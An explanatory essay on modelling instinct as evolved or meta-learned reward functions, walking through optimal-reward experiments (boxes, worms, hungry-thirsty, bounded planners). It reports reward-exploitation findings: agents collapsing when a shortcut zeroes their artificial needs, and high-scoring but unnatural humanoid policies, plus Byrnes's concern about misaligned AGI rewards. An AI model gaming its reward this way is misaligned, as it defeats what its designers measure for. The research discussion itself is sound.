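# Evolving and meta-learning intrinsic reward functions as computational models of instinct

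## Instincts as reward functions and the two levels of search

In everyday speech, an instinct is something an animal does without having learned it, as when a spider spins a web. Much of what animals inherit, however, is a liking or an aversion, which determines what the animal will learn to seek or avoid but leaves its behaviour open. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error, has an exact counterpart in the reward function, which turns an agent's experience into the signal its learning algorithm is designed to maximise. Several groups of researchers have modelled instinct by using an automated search, often a simulated version of natural selection, to find a reward function instead of writing one by hand. They then examine the result. Some of the rewards found this way concern food or curiosity, and others are social, meaning that they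 depend on the presence, behaviour or outcomes of other agents.

The taste for sweetness is an example. Most newborn mammals, including humans, respond to sweet tastes with sucking and positive facial expressions, according to the 2025 twin study *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*. The review *Developmental Perspectives on Nutrition and Obesity From Gestation to Adolescence* explains that the preference appears within hours of birth and most likely evolved because sweet foods are high in energy. But a monkey born with this preference still has to learn where to find fruit. Perhaps as few as 4% of the trees in a primate's range bear fruit at any one time, according to another review, *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior*, and primates cope by learning, for instance, which visible features of a tree go with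 food.

Discussions of instinct often confuse fitness, reward, learned value and behaviour, which are distinct in the monkey. Its fitness is its success under natural selection, roughly the number of surviving offspring; in a simulation, the researcher substitutes a score for the whole lifetime, such as food eaten. Its reward is the signal that sweetness on the tongue triggers. Its learned value is the worth it comes to attach to a particular tree because it has tasted sweetness there before. Its behaviour is the route it takes in the morning. Any of these can change without the others. For example, an artificial sweetener delivers the reward but does almost nothing for fitness, and a tree that other animals stripped yesterday keeps its learned value until the monkey makes a wasted trip or two and the value falls.

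### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes a state (such as where it is and whether it is hungry), takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The reward is its only feedback and doesn't identify the correct action, so the agent has to try different actions to find out which ones earn high rewards.

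What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the total reward it can expect from now on. Most algorithms discount this total, so that later rewards count for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the one after that, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a fruit worth 1 adds 1 to the return if it comes on the next step and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later.

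A value function is the agent's running estimate of the return from each state. Many algorithms improve it with a small correction after every step. The agent adds the reward it just received to γ times its estimate for the new state, then moves its estimate for the previous state part of the way towards that sum. Suppose that γ is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, each correction goes half the way, and a monkey passes through a clearing to reach a tree, where it eats a fruit worth 1. After the first trip, the tree has a value of 0.5 and the clearing still has a value of zero. On the second trip, the clearing rises to 0.225 (half of 0.9 × 0.5) because it leads to the tree, and the tree then rises to 0.75. Value spreads backwards from the fruit along the path that leads to it. After enough trips, the monkey will head for the clearing even though it has never eaten anything there.

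All this machinery takes the reward function as given. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) points out that the theory does not cover how reward signals are generated. He counts this as an advantage, because the same algorithms can then be used for many problems. But it leaves a gap, because the reward function has so much influence on the result. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. An agent like AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, becomes very good at winning if it receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the signs are swapped, the same learning algorithm makes it very good at losing.

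### Primary reward, secondary reward and the meaning of "intrinsic"

Psychologists distinguished primary from secondary rewards long before computer scientists drew a related distinction. A primary reward works because the animal evolved to respond to it. A secondary reward becomes rewarding during the animal's life by repeatedly coming before a primary one. For the monkey, sweetness is a primary reward and the sight of the clearing is a secondary one. In reinforcement learning, the reward function supplies primary reward and the value function supplies secondary reward, because a rise in the predicted return can itself reinforce the action that caused it.

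Clark Hull, whose drive theory was very influential in the mid-twentieth century, limited primary rewards to those tied to hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, and held that everything else an animal seeks derives from these through learning. Experiments contradicted this. Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no food on offer, and hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before eating, or cross an electrified grid to reach one. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reviews two reasons why such curiosity cannot be a learned, or secondary, reward. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to associate exploring with being fed. And a secondary reward fades unless the primary one keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore goes on motivating animals. Curiosity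 therefore seems to be built in. This matters for social drives too, because it shows that a primary reward need not correct a bodily deficit.

Psychologists call behaviour of this kind intrinsically motivated, meaning that the animal does it for its own sake and not for a prize. Singh and colleagues argue that intrinsic rewards can't be defined as those that come from inside the animal, because every reward signal an animal gets is internal. In the standard diagram of reinforcement learning, the environment sends rewards to the agent. They argue that this agent corresponds only to the part of the animal that learns from reward, and that its "environment" includes the rest of the body and brain. A piece of fruit is an object in the world, but the nervous system produces the reward signal when the animal tastes it, and produces a weaker one when the animal is full. The same holds for a pat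 on the head. The source of the triggering information doesn't distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic rewards either, because curiosity usually needs an outside object and hunger depends on the state of the body.

They instead ask how directly the rewarded thing affects fitness. Eating affects it fairly directly, whereas childhood play, the one people call intrinsically rewarding, affects it through a long and uncertain chain of consequences. On this view, the two differ in degree. Even sex, as Singh and colleagues note, only predicts evolutionary success. "Intrinsic reward" therefore means a built-in reward for things whose link to fitness is indirect, such as exploring or seeing others do well.

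### Two nested searches

If primary rewards come from evolution and values come from experience, one search runs inside another. The inner search is learning within a single lifetime, under a fixed reward function. The outer search runs across many lifetimes and changes the reward function according to fitness.

In a simulation, the researcher gives a candidate reward function to a newborn agent that knows nothing. The agent lives out its life in an environment drawn at random from some range, learning to get more of whatever the candidate rewards. The researcher then scores the life by fitness, which the agent may never have perceived, and repeats the process in other environments to get an average for that candidate before testing the next. The candidate with the highest expected fitness is the optimal reward function for that kind of learner in that range of environments, whether or not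 it resembles the fitness score.

Singh and colleagues expected the two loops to pick up different kinds of regularity, and tested this in a grid world with two boxes that could hold food. The boxes stood in different corners in different environments but never moved during an agent's life, and an agent always had to open a box before it could eat. Fitness was the amount of food eaten. The best reward function their search found rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. It could not encode the boxes' locations, because the researchers had left location out of the features a reward could depend on, so each agent learned the locations for itself. The design therefore imposed part of the division of labour, while the reward for opening boxes emerged from the search. Barto draws the general lesson with an example close to the monkey's. Evolution might make the stable features of places with food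 rewarding to approach, but not a particular location, unless animals had found food there for many generations.

An inner loop is useful because fitness itself would be a poor reward for an individual animal to learn from. An essay in the magazine Asterisk on Byrnes's work observes that a reward for survival or reproduction would come far too late to teach a young animal anything. Such a reward would also carry very little information. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on nested optimisation, compares the situation to running a company whose only feedback is whether it eventually goes bankrupt, which is a single bit to guide millions of decisions. An outer loop can use such feedback because it compares many whole lives, but this makes it extremely slow. The inner loop is fast because its rewards arrive often, but it is fallible because rewards that frequent are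 only proxies for fitness. If a proxy leads learners badly astray, the outer loop eventually discards it.

In 2018, DeepMind researchers built a system with two levels of search to play capture the flag in a video game. During a match, each agent learned from internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. Between matches, a slower process compared the 30 agents by how often they won and replaced weak agents with mutated copies of stronger ones, adjusting how much reward the agents received for each event.

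### What the outer loop changes

The copies in that system inherited both a reward function and what the earlier agents had already learned about playing. Which of these an outer search passes on matters a good deal for an account of instinct, and there are three main possibilities.

An outer search can select behaviour directly. In one well-known method, thousands of slightly different neural networks play the same video game, and their scores determine the next average network. No network learns while it plays. The biological parallel is what ethologists call a fixed action pattern, a more or less ready-made response that the right stimulus triggers. Such an agent may share food with its neighbours, but that doesn't show that it finds sharing rewarding or would learn a new way to share if the old one stopped working.

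An outer search can instead select the learning rule. Researchers have used such searches to set the discount factor, to find the objective that a learner's updates should follow, and to train networks that hold a whole learning strategy in their memory. For example, a network can be trained on many runs of a maze where food lies to the left or right and occasionally changes sides. The network can learn to count recent failures and switch sides after a few of them. This is a good way to find out where the food is, and it would work equally well if the maze contained something else.

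The third possibility is to select only the reward function, and this is the one that models instinct in the sense relevant to social drives. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) isolates this case by starting every lifetime with a randomly initialised policy, so that only the reward function carries over from one life to the next. (The paper uses "extrinsic reward" for the task score, which serves as fitness, and "intrinsic reward" for the reward function that the search produces.) It describes a policy as capturing "how" to behave and a reward as capturing "what" to strive for. Knowledge of what to strive for takes longer to show because it affects behaviour only through learning, but it generalises better. The learned rewards still worked when the experimenters changed the environment's dynamics or gave the reward to a different kind of learner,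 whereas transferred policies did not handle such changes well. Similarly, an inherited sequence of climbing movements would fail a monkey with unusually long arms, but an inherited liking for fruit would still help it learn to feed itself.

The distinction between reward functions and learning rules is less clear than this suggests. Zheng and colleagues class their method among those that learn update rules, since the reward function helps determine each update. The practical test is probably transfer. If a quite different learner can use the learned component, and pursues the same goals as a result, the component is functioning as a reward.

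### Why social instincts are of interest

Much of the recent interest in this subject comes from Byrnes's picture of the brain. *Two subsystems* divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of its volume and includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and a Steering Subsystem, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Learning Subsystem starts out knowing nothing and builds its model of the world from experience. The Steering Subsystem contains logic specified by the genes, and the brain's reward function is centred there. Byrnes argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from this reward function. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) defines the social part of the reward function as a set of innate reactions and drives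 that underlie friendship, norm-following, the sense of justice and spite. In it he tries to explain how fixed circuits can respond to an insult, for example, when the brain has to learn what an insult is.

He concludes that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) built on similar principles would also need a reward function, which its programmers would have to supply. He expects an AGI with the wrong reward function to be indifferent to whether people live or die, and he thinks nobody yet knows the right one.

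Not everyone accepts the premises. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker hold that the cortex has much innate structure, and Byrnes grants that neuroscientists dispute whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all, partly because they define the term differently. The essay in Asterisk, which is sympathetic to the theory, cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had put most of its specific instructions there, but it gives little evidence about whether any of those cells make kindness rewarding. The essay also concedes that the theory would have little to offer AI safety if large language models are enough for general intelligence.

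The problem arises even under a weaker biological premise than Byrnes's. If human social drives come even partly from innate reward, then natural selection is an outer search that found a reward function which leads to compassion, at least some of the time. Researchers can run their own outer searches on far simpler agents, but it is disputed whether they should do this or work out the drives from the brain. Much depends on whether an outer search guided only by fitness rediscovers social drives like ours, and on what can be learned from its results about which rewards produce cooperative or caring agents. Experiments can address both questions.

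## What makes a reward function optimal

In their 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward function with a formula. In slightly simplified notation, it reads:

r* = argmax over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], where E ~ P(E) and h ~ ⟨A(r), E⟩

"Argmax" picks out the member of R that makes the next quantity largest, 𝔼 means the average over chance, and ~ means "drawn at random from". The other symbols are:

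- A, the agent, including its learning algorithm, its memory and settings such as its discount factor.
- R, the set of reward functions that the search considers. Each one turns features of what the agent has observed and done into a number.
- E, a single environment, and P(E), the probability that a lifetime takes place in it.
- h, the history of one lifetime, meaning everything that A observes and does in E while it learns from reward function r.
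- F, the fitness function, which gives the whole history one score.

The average covers both the environments the agent might be born into and what might happen to it there. Suppose half of all environments are wet and half are dry. One reward function leads to 10 meals in a wet environment and 2 in a dry one, an average of 6. Another leads to 7 meals in both. The second is better by this definition, although it does worse in every wet environment.

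Singh and colleagues require the set R to contain the fitness-based reward, whose total over a lifetime equals the fitness of that lifetime. If fitness is the number of children, this reward is 1 at each birth and 0 at all other times. Because r* is the best member of R, it does at least as well in expected fitness as the fitness-based reward, but the two could be the same function. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by valuing only the number of its descendants. Any advantage for a different reward has to come from the learner's limits, such as a short life, and only experiments can show how large that advantage is.

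The guarantee holds for the true r*, which a search rarely finds. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used an evolutionary algorithm to look for rewards that help an agent learn small puzzles with keys and doors. The three best candidates scored between 0.68 and 0.71 during the search, where 1 would mean success throughout training. With fresh random seeds, they scored only 0.50 to 0.60. Metoyer suspects that the search had favoured lucky candidates, although three finalists from a random search improved on retesting. This problem does not worry Singh and colleagues, because their argument requires only rewards that beat others, not a perfect one.

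### The Boxes experiment

Singh and colleagues ran such a search in an experiment with two boxes of food. Barriers divide a grid of 6 by 6 squares into four connected rooms. The boxes stand in two of the four corners, so there are six possible environments. When the agent opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. The prey inside escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent has to eat during the half-open step. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 per step. The agent is satiated for one step after eating and hungry the rest of the time.

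The agent uses Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated return from each action in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes acts at random. Its discount factor of 0.99 affects only its learning. Fitness counts every meal equally, no matter when the agent eats it.

Each candidate reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each of seven combinations of hunger and box status. The researchers tried about 54,000 candidates, which works out to fewer than five values per combination, and chose the values partly from experience with the task. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of random action separately for each candidate, so that none would lose just because of unsuitable settings.

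They ran the experiment under two conditions and averaged the results over 200 sampled environments. In the constant condition, a lifetime lasts 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contain food. In the step condition, a lifetime lasts 20,000 steps and there is no food at all for the first 10,000. The second condition is an extreme version of childhood, in which nothing the agent does can raise its fitness until later. These are the best reward functions they found, next to the best fitness-based ones:

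| State of the agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
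| Hungry, one half-open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the constant condition, the best function gives a positive reward for a half-open box even when the agent is hungry. In the step condition, every hungry state has a negative reward, but the reward is −0.01 if a box is half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Opening a box therefore raises the reward for that step by 0.04. During the half of the agent's life without food, this difference is the only thing that makes one action better than another, and it is enough to teach the agent where the boxes are and how to get to them. When food appears, the agent starts eating at close to its full rate. An agent with the best fitness-based reward has received −0.01 at every step until then, whatever it did, so it has to learn from scratch that boxes lead to food.

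The small negative rewards for hunger in the fitness-based columns also encourage exploration. The agent's estimates start near zero, so these rewards soon push its estimate for each action it tries below those for untried actions, and it tries those instead. A reward of zero for hunger would keep the same preference for eating but remove this effect, and Singh and colleagues found that it did much worse. The best reward function therefore outperformed a fitness-based reward that already encouraged some exploration, and it did so in both conditions.

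It also made the agent run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both, whereas the agent with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. Running between them works better because an open box takes ten steps to close on average, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer. (The researchers chose the closing probability to ensure this.) The extra reward for being satiated with both boxes open probably encourages this behavior, since the other box is likely to be open only if the agent has just been there.

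Agents with some of the other candidate rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time but ate less. Eating takes a step that the agent could spend walking to the next box, so if the reward for opening is too high relative to the reward for eating, the agent doesn't eat. The search therefore had to balance the two rewards.

### Rewarding the agent for what it has not done lately

The second experiment in the 2010 paper uses a reward that depends on the agent's past. A bird lives on a 3-by-3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. Once the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

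This bird plans ahead by counting what has followed each action in each state, building a model of its world from the counts, and picking the best action according to the model. But the model assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant, which is false here because the worm's location depends on where the bird last ate. As a result, the model predicts food in places where the bird has found food before.

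Singh and colleagues searched over weighted sums of two features. One is 1 when the bird is satiated and 0 otherwise. The other is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. An action it took two steps ago scores 0.5, and one it took a hundred steps ago scores 0.99. The results, averaged over 200 sampled environments, were:

| Reward function | Weight on satiation | Weight on neglected actions | Worms eaten |
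|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

With the fitness-based reward, the bird typically ate about one worm in its life and then got stuck. It would have done far better by moving at random. The best reward function weighted neglected actions nearly seven times as heavily as satiation. This kept the bird checking the corridors systematically, and the bird ate a worm about every 24 steps. Much of this gap comes from how badly the planner was matched to the bird's world, but the result still shows that an agent can fail almost completely when its reward is exactly what the outer loop measures.

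Singh and colleagues distinguish these rewards from shaping rewards, a standard device in reinforcement learning that speeds up learning without changing which policy is optimal. They argue that shaping rewards amount to a different set of starting estimates, which experience eventually overwrites. The reward for opening boxes, however, has to persist through 10,000 steps without food, and the bird needs its reward for neglected actions all its life because it never gets better at predicting where the next worm will be.

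### The hungry-thirsty experiment

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) had introduced the framework a year earlier with an experiment on thirst. It uses the same 6 by 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differ between lifetimes but stay fixed within each one. Eating relieves hunger for one step and adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 per step. The agent therefore has to go back and forth between the two corners.

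The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave:

- −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty
- −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty
- 1.0 for being satiated but thirsty
- 0.5 for being neither

The last two numbers don't show a preference for thirst, because the agent is so rarely satiated that the researchers left those states out when they measured the effect of thirst. In the hungry states, thirst lowers the agent's reward by a further 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst in these states, and fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. With larger penalties, agents spent more time free of thirst but ate less.

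Human designers find this balance difficult. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to write a reward function for a modified version of the task. Only 14 wrote one that still made the right behaviour optimal when food and water were in opposite corners. One participant gave a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. With the food far away, the best policy under that reward function was to stay at the water. Researchers still use the task to study how people choose rewards, for example in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025).

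As with the agent and the boxes, the reward functions of the bird and the thirsty agent captured what was true in every environment (the bird will need to keep looking, and thirst prevents eating), while planning or learning dealt with what varied. The bird's reward also suggests a point that Singh and colleagues and Barto both make: an animal's own body and brain are among the most constant parts of its world across generations, so we should expect evolved rewards to depend on internal things such as memory and surprise. This would explain why curiosity seems to come from within.

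### Optimal relative to what?

Every symbol in the formula, including the agent, stands for a choice, and a different choice can produce a different r*. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 reward functions in their version of the hungry-thirsty task, also with a Q-learning agent. At the 2009 experiment's discount factor of 0.99, the best one gave −0.05 for hunger and 0.5 for satiation and ignored thirst, so it no longer rewarded water. Two changes in the design may explain this. Their agents had 400,000 learning steps, in episodes of 200, which may have been long enough to learn what water was good for. They also did not include −0.01 among the values they tried, so their search could not have found a penalty of exactly 0.04.

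They then lowered the discount factor to 0.8. The new ranking of the reward functions was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. Replacing the learning algorithm usually had a similar effect in a smaller test with 107 reward functions. A drive found by a search may therefore depend as much on the simulated learner as on its environment.

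Which reward function is optimal also depends on the range of environments used in the search. Metoyer selected a reward function that rewards the agent for reducing four artificial "needs", such as the need to see a new view or to pick something up. It helped on a puzzle not used in the search. Metoyer then retrained agents with an extra action that set all the needs to zero without penalty. On one of the original puzzles, the average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, worse than with no added reward. The search environments hadn't included this shortcut, so the search didn't select against rewards that were vulnerable to it, much as artificial sweeteners exploit the taste for sugar.

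The formula holds P(E) fixed, which creates a further difficulty for social instincts. If an agent's environment includes other agents whose reward functions are also evolving, the best reward function for that agent depends on what the others have inherited, and so changes as the search goes on.

The researcher chooses the measure of fitness, and the search optimizes that measure even when it differs from what the researcher wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward functions and revises them after seeing how well agents trained on them perform. In tasks that asked a simulated humanoid to walk or crawl, 9 of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. In nature, nobody chooses the measure of fitness. *Illuminating the Three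 Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that a formal account of goals therefore also needs a formal account of the evolutionary process that generates them. The optimal-reward framework lacks one because it takes F as given.

The set R limits which reward functions can emerge. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) uses the framework to study why people get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. Its reward functions were weighted sums of three terms: the task's own reward, that reward minus what the agent expected, and that reward minus a level the agent aspired to. Agents with the two extra terms learned faster in many environments, partly because dissatisfaction made them explore, but they did badly if the aspiration level was too high. This is good evidence that comparison can help a learner, but it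 can't show that evolution would favor comparison over some fourth term that was not in the set. Metoyer's results include a better reward outside the set. On the new puzzle, agents with the selected reward solved the task in 4 of 20 runs, while agents with an older, hand-designed reward solved it in all 20. The older reward could respond specifically to picking up a key and opening the locked door, and the search had no access to those events. Similarly, no search will discover a reward for kindness if its candidate rewards cannot depend on how others are doing.

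### Is there a line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward?

In both the boxes and the worms experiments, the best reward function rewarded eating and also something that led to eating only later. Under the formula, both rewards matter only if they raise expected fitness, so Singh and colleagues put intrinsic and extrinsic rewards on a single continuum, ordered by how directly they relate to fitness. Barto compares them to basic and applied research. Applied research aims at a particular result and basic research produces results by a longer and less certain route, but someone watching a single experiment might not be able to tell which it was. He also sees a parallel with secondary reward, since evolution makes an activity rewarding because it predicts reproductive success, much as learning makes a stimulus rewarding because it predicts primary reward.

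The reward for water is hard to classify as intrinsic or extrinsic. Drinking adds nothing to fitness and helps only after a walk to the food, whereas opening a box in the constant condition makes a meal possible on the next step. Judged by directness alone, drinking would be the more intrinsically rewarding of the two. But in 2009, before they had proposed the continuum, Singh and colleagues labelled the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic. Most people would probably agree with them, because drinking satisfies a bodily need and opening empty boxes looks like play.

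Researchers have proposed other definitions to capture this difference. *Learning autonomy in two or three steps* discusses one by the psychologist Gianluca Baldassarre, in which extrinsic motivations respond to the needs of the body and intrinsic ones to skills and knowledge detected within the brain. Thirst is clearly extrinsic under this definition, but the reward for opening boxes fits neither category well because it responds to the state of a box, not to a bodily need or anything the agent has learned. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives a stricter criterion, under which an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, regardless of what they mean. The bird's reward for neglected actions meets this criterion because it applies equally to any action,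 but the reward for half-open boxes does not because it concerns boxes in particular.

So kinds of reward function differ in ways that directness doesn't capture, and the claim that no hard and fast features separate intrinsic from extrinsic reward is too strong. The experiments support the narrower claim that selection can produce both kinds by the same process and for the same reason.

Social rewards fit the rival definitions poorly. Pleasure at someone else's success meets no need of one's own body, but it isn't a response to one's own knowledge either, and it depends heavily on what the event means. It does fit on the continuum, though its position depends on who the other person is. If fitness is the number of surviving offspring, a parent's reward for feeding its child is at least as direct as its reward for feeding itself. A reward for a stranger's good fortune could raise fitness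 only less directly, for example if the stranger later returned a favour.

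## How the best reward depends on the learner's limits

The bird on the 3-by-3 grid needed a reward for neglected actions because its model of the world was wrong. With a better model, it might have done just as well with a reward only for eating. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, claimed more generally that a reward that differs from fitness helps by making up for one of the learner's limits, and that which reward helps depends on the limit. Sorg (2011) developed the theory in *The Optimal Reward Problem*. Both works are about engineers who build agents, so the engineer's goal takes the place of fitness.

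As Sorg notes, an agent that is bad at maximising fitness will generally be bad at maximising other things too. A reward other than fitness can help only if the agent finds it easier to learn or plan with, and if pursuing it also raises fitness. In an example Sorg takes from Samuelson and Swinkels, many people fear a snake even after being told it is harmless. People are poor at telling snakes apart, and testing a guess can be fatal, so a fear of all snakes can serve them better than a fear that depends on identifying the species.

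### Why an unlimited agent gains nothing

The argument that any gain must come from a limit has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a given environment, an agent's expected fitness depends only on its behaviour, meaning the rule that links everything it has observed and done so far to its next action.
2. An unlimited agent with the fitness-based reward follows the rule with the highest expected fitness out of all possible rules.
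3. An agent with any other reward function also follows one of these rules.
4. So no other reward function can lead to higher expected fitness than the unlimited agent already has.

An unlimited agent need not know which environment it is in, but it must weigh all the possibilities correctly and explore exactly as much as is worthwhile. Sorg treats a range of environments as a single environment that begins with a random choice among them. Rewarding curiosity would not help such an agent, because it already explores whenever exploring is worthwhile. Computing this behaviour is generally intractable, so all real learners fall short of it.

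If a different reward raises fitness, the learner must have some limit, but not every limited learner benefits from a different reward. An agent that neither plans nor learns will behave the same way whatever its reward, so Sorg and colleagues expected the benefit to be greatest for agents with intermediate abilities.

### Experiments with limited agents

They tested this with the bird and its three corridors, but let the bird see the worm from anywhere. They varied how far ahead the bird could plan from 0 to 9 steps, and it never needed more than 8 to foresee a meal. At each planning depth, they searched for the best combination of a reward for eating and a reward for neglected actions. At depth 0, the bird moved at random whatever the reward. At depth 8 or more, the fitness-based reward was already optimal. In between, the added reward helped a great deal, and at some depths it helped at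 least as much as planning two more steps ahead. A bird too far from the worm to foresee eating it has no basis for choosing between actions, so it wanders. The reward for neglected actions makes it search systematically until the worm comes within range.

In three further experiments, the agents could plan as far ahead as they liked but had a faulty picture of the world. The figures are the average amount of food eaten per step, over 200,000 steps and 200 trials:

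| Limit of the agent | Random behaviour | Fitness-based reward | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the worm only from the same square | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Cannot tell two dark squares apart | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Has a model that misses how the wind works | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The first row shows a longer run of the original corridor experiment. The comparison agent remembers which corridors it has checked since its last meal and plans accordingly. With the best reward, the forgetful bird ate about 65% as much as this agent.

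In the dark-room experiment, the worm alternated between two corners, and a direct route between them led through two dark squares. The squares looked identical to the agent, so its model treated them as one place with exits on both sides. With the fitness-based reward, the agent kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because it expected to emerge on the other side some of the time. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.267 to eating, 0.047 to actions the agent had rarely tried, and −0.963 to transitions that its model had recently predicted badly. Sorg compares this last term, a penalty, to anxiety. The error measure averages overestimates against underestimates, so chance errors mostly cancel out and systematic ones remain. With this reward function, the agent learned to take the longer route around the dark squares.

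An unlimited agent would probably walk straight through the room, but the comparison figure in that row is for the best agent that avoids it. The reward therefore produced behaviour close to the best available to an agent with this defect, rather than ideal behaviour.

In the windy world, a fan blows the agent away from the worm, but in the agent's model, movement doesn't depend on where the worm is. The best weights were nearly the same as in the dark room. When the researchers swapped the two reward functions, each worked almost as well in the other world as in its own. This suggests the best reward depended more on the agent's type of defect than on the details of the world, although two small, similar worlds are weak evidence.

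The researchers designed all these worlds to expose particular limits, so the size of the gains may not generalise. They also used acrobot, a standard test in which an agent learns to swing a two-part arm above a line. An extra reward for height helped there too, except when the agent had the coarsest representation of the arm's position.

A short life is another limit, and it can make the best reward function rank two foods in the opposite order from their fitness values. In an experiment from Sorg's thesis, an agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each in fitness, or carry a worm to another corner and eat a fish, worth 1. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. In lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward function made worms very rewarding and fish strongly aversive, because an agent that learned to fish would have had too little time left to benefit. In longer lives, the best reward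 function made fish rewarding and worms aversive. The agent with the best version of the fitness-based reward switched to fish only when lives lasted about 40,000 steps.

If the set of candidate reward functions is rich enough, it can include one that specifies the agent's every action. Sorg describes a reward function that gives 0 for the action a particular policy would choose and −1 for every other action. An agent that looks one step ahead will follow that policy exactly, even if it knows nothing about the world. Such a reward is effectively an inherited behaviour, like the fixed action patterns of ethology, and lacks the flexibility that makes inherited rewards useful.

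### The cost of finding a good reward

These results ignore the computing time needed to search for a reward. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) therefore distinguishes two kinds of mitigation. A reward function *weakly* mitigates a learner's limits if the learner achieves higher fitness with it than with the fitness-based reward, however much computing time the search took. Mitigation is *strong* if, with a fixed budget of computing time, an agent does better by spending part of the budget on a search for rewards than by spending all of it on choosing actions.

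Their agents have two components, one that plans using the current reward function and one that adjusts this function according to the true score. In a small foraging world, these agents beat ordinary planners when both had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the ordinary planners won because they could look far enough ahead. In a larger world, with a planner that samples possible futures, adjusting the reward helped below about 8 milliseconds if the agent had a correct model, and at every time limit tested if it had to learn the model. In the board game Othello, adjusting the reward nearly doubled the time per decision at the most demanding setting, but the two-component agents still played better than ordinary ones given equal time.

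A slight reduction in the computation needed to search for a reward function is probably enough for an account of instinct, since the search is spread over many generations and each animal inherits the result. But a researcher who wants to use such a search has to supply the computation.

### The same reward in a stronger learner

The thresholds show that a good enough planner stops benefiting from extra rewards. Extra rewards can also do harm. In an invented example, an animal lives for at most 20 steps. A small food, worth 1 unit of fitness, lies two steps to its left. A landmark lies three steps to its right, and a large food, worth 10, lies three steps beyond the landmark. The animal can eat the large food only up to step 10, and eating either food ends its life. Its reward for each food equals the food's fitness, and it may also have an inherited reward of 2 for each visit to the landmark,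 which it can collect every second step by stepping off and back on. It replans at every step, doesn't discount later rewards, and takes the sooner of two equally good options.

| Planner | Fitness without the landmark reward | Fitness with the landmark reward |
|---|---|---|
| Looks 3 steps ahead | 1 | 10 |
| Sees the whole life | 10 | 0 |

Without the landmark reward, the short-sighted animal eats the small food because it can't foresee the large one. Adding the reward makes the animal prefer the landmark (2) to the small food (1). From the landmark, it can foresee the large food, which it eats at step 6.

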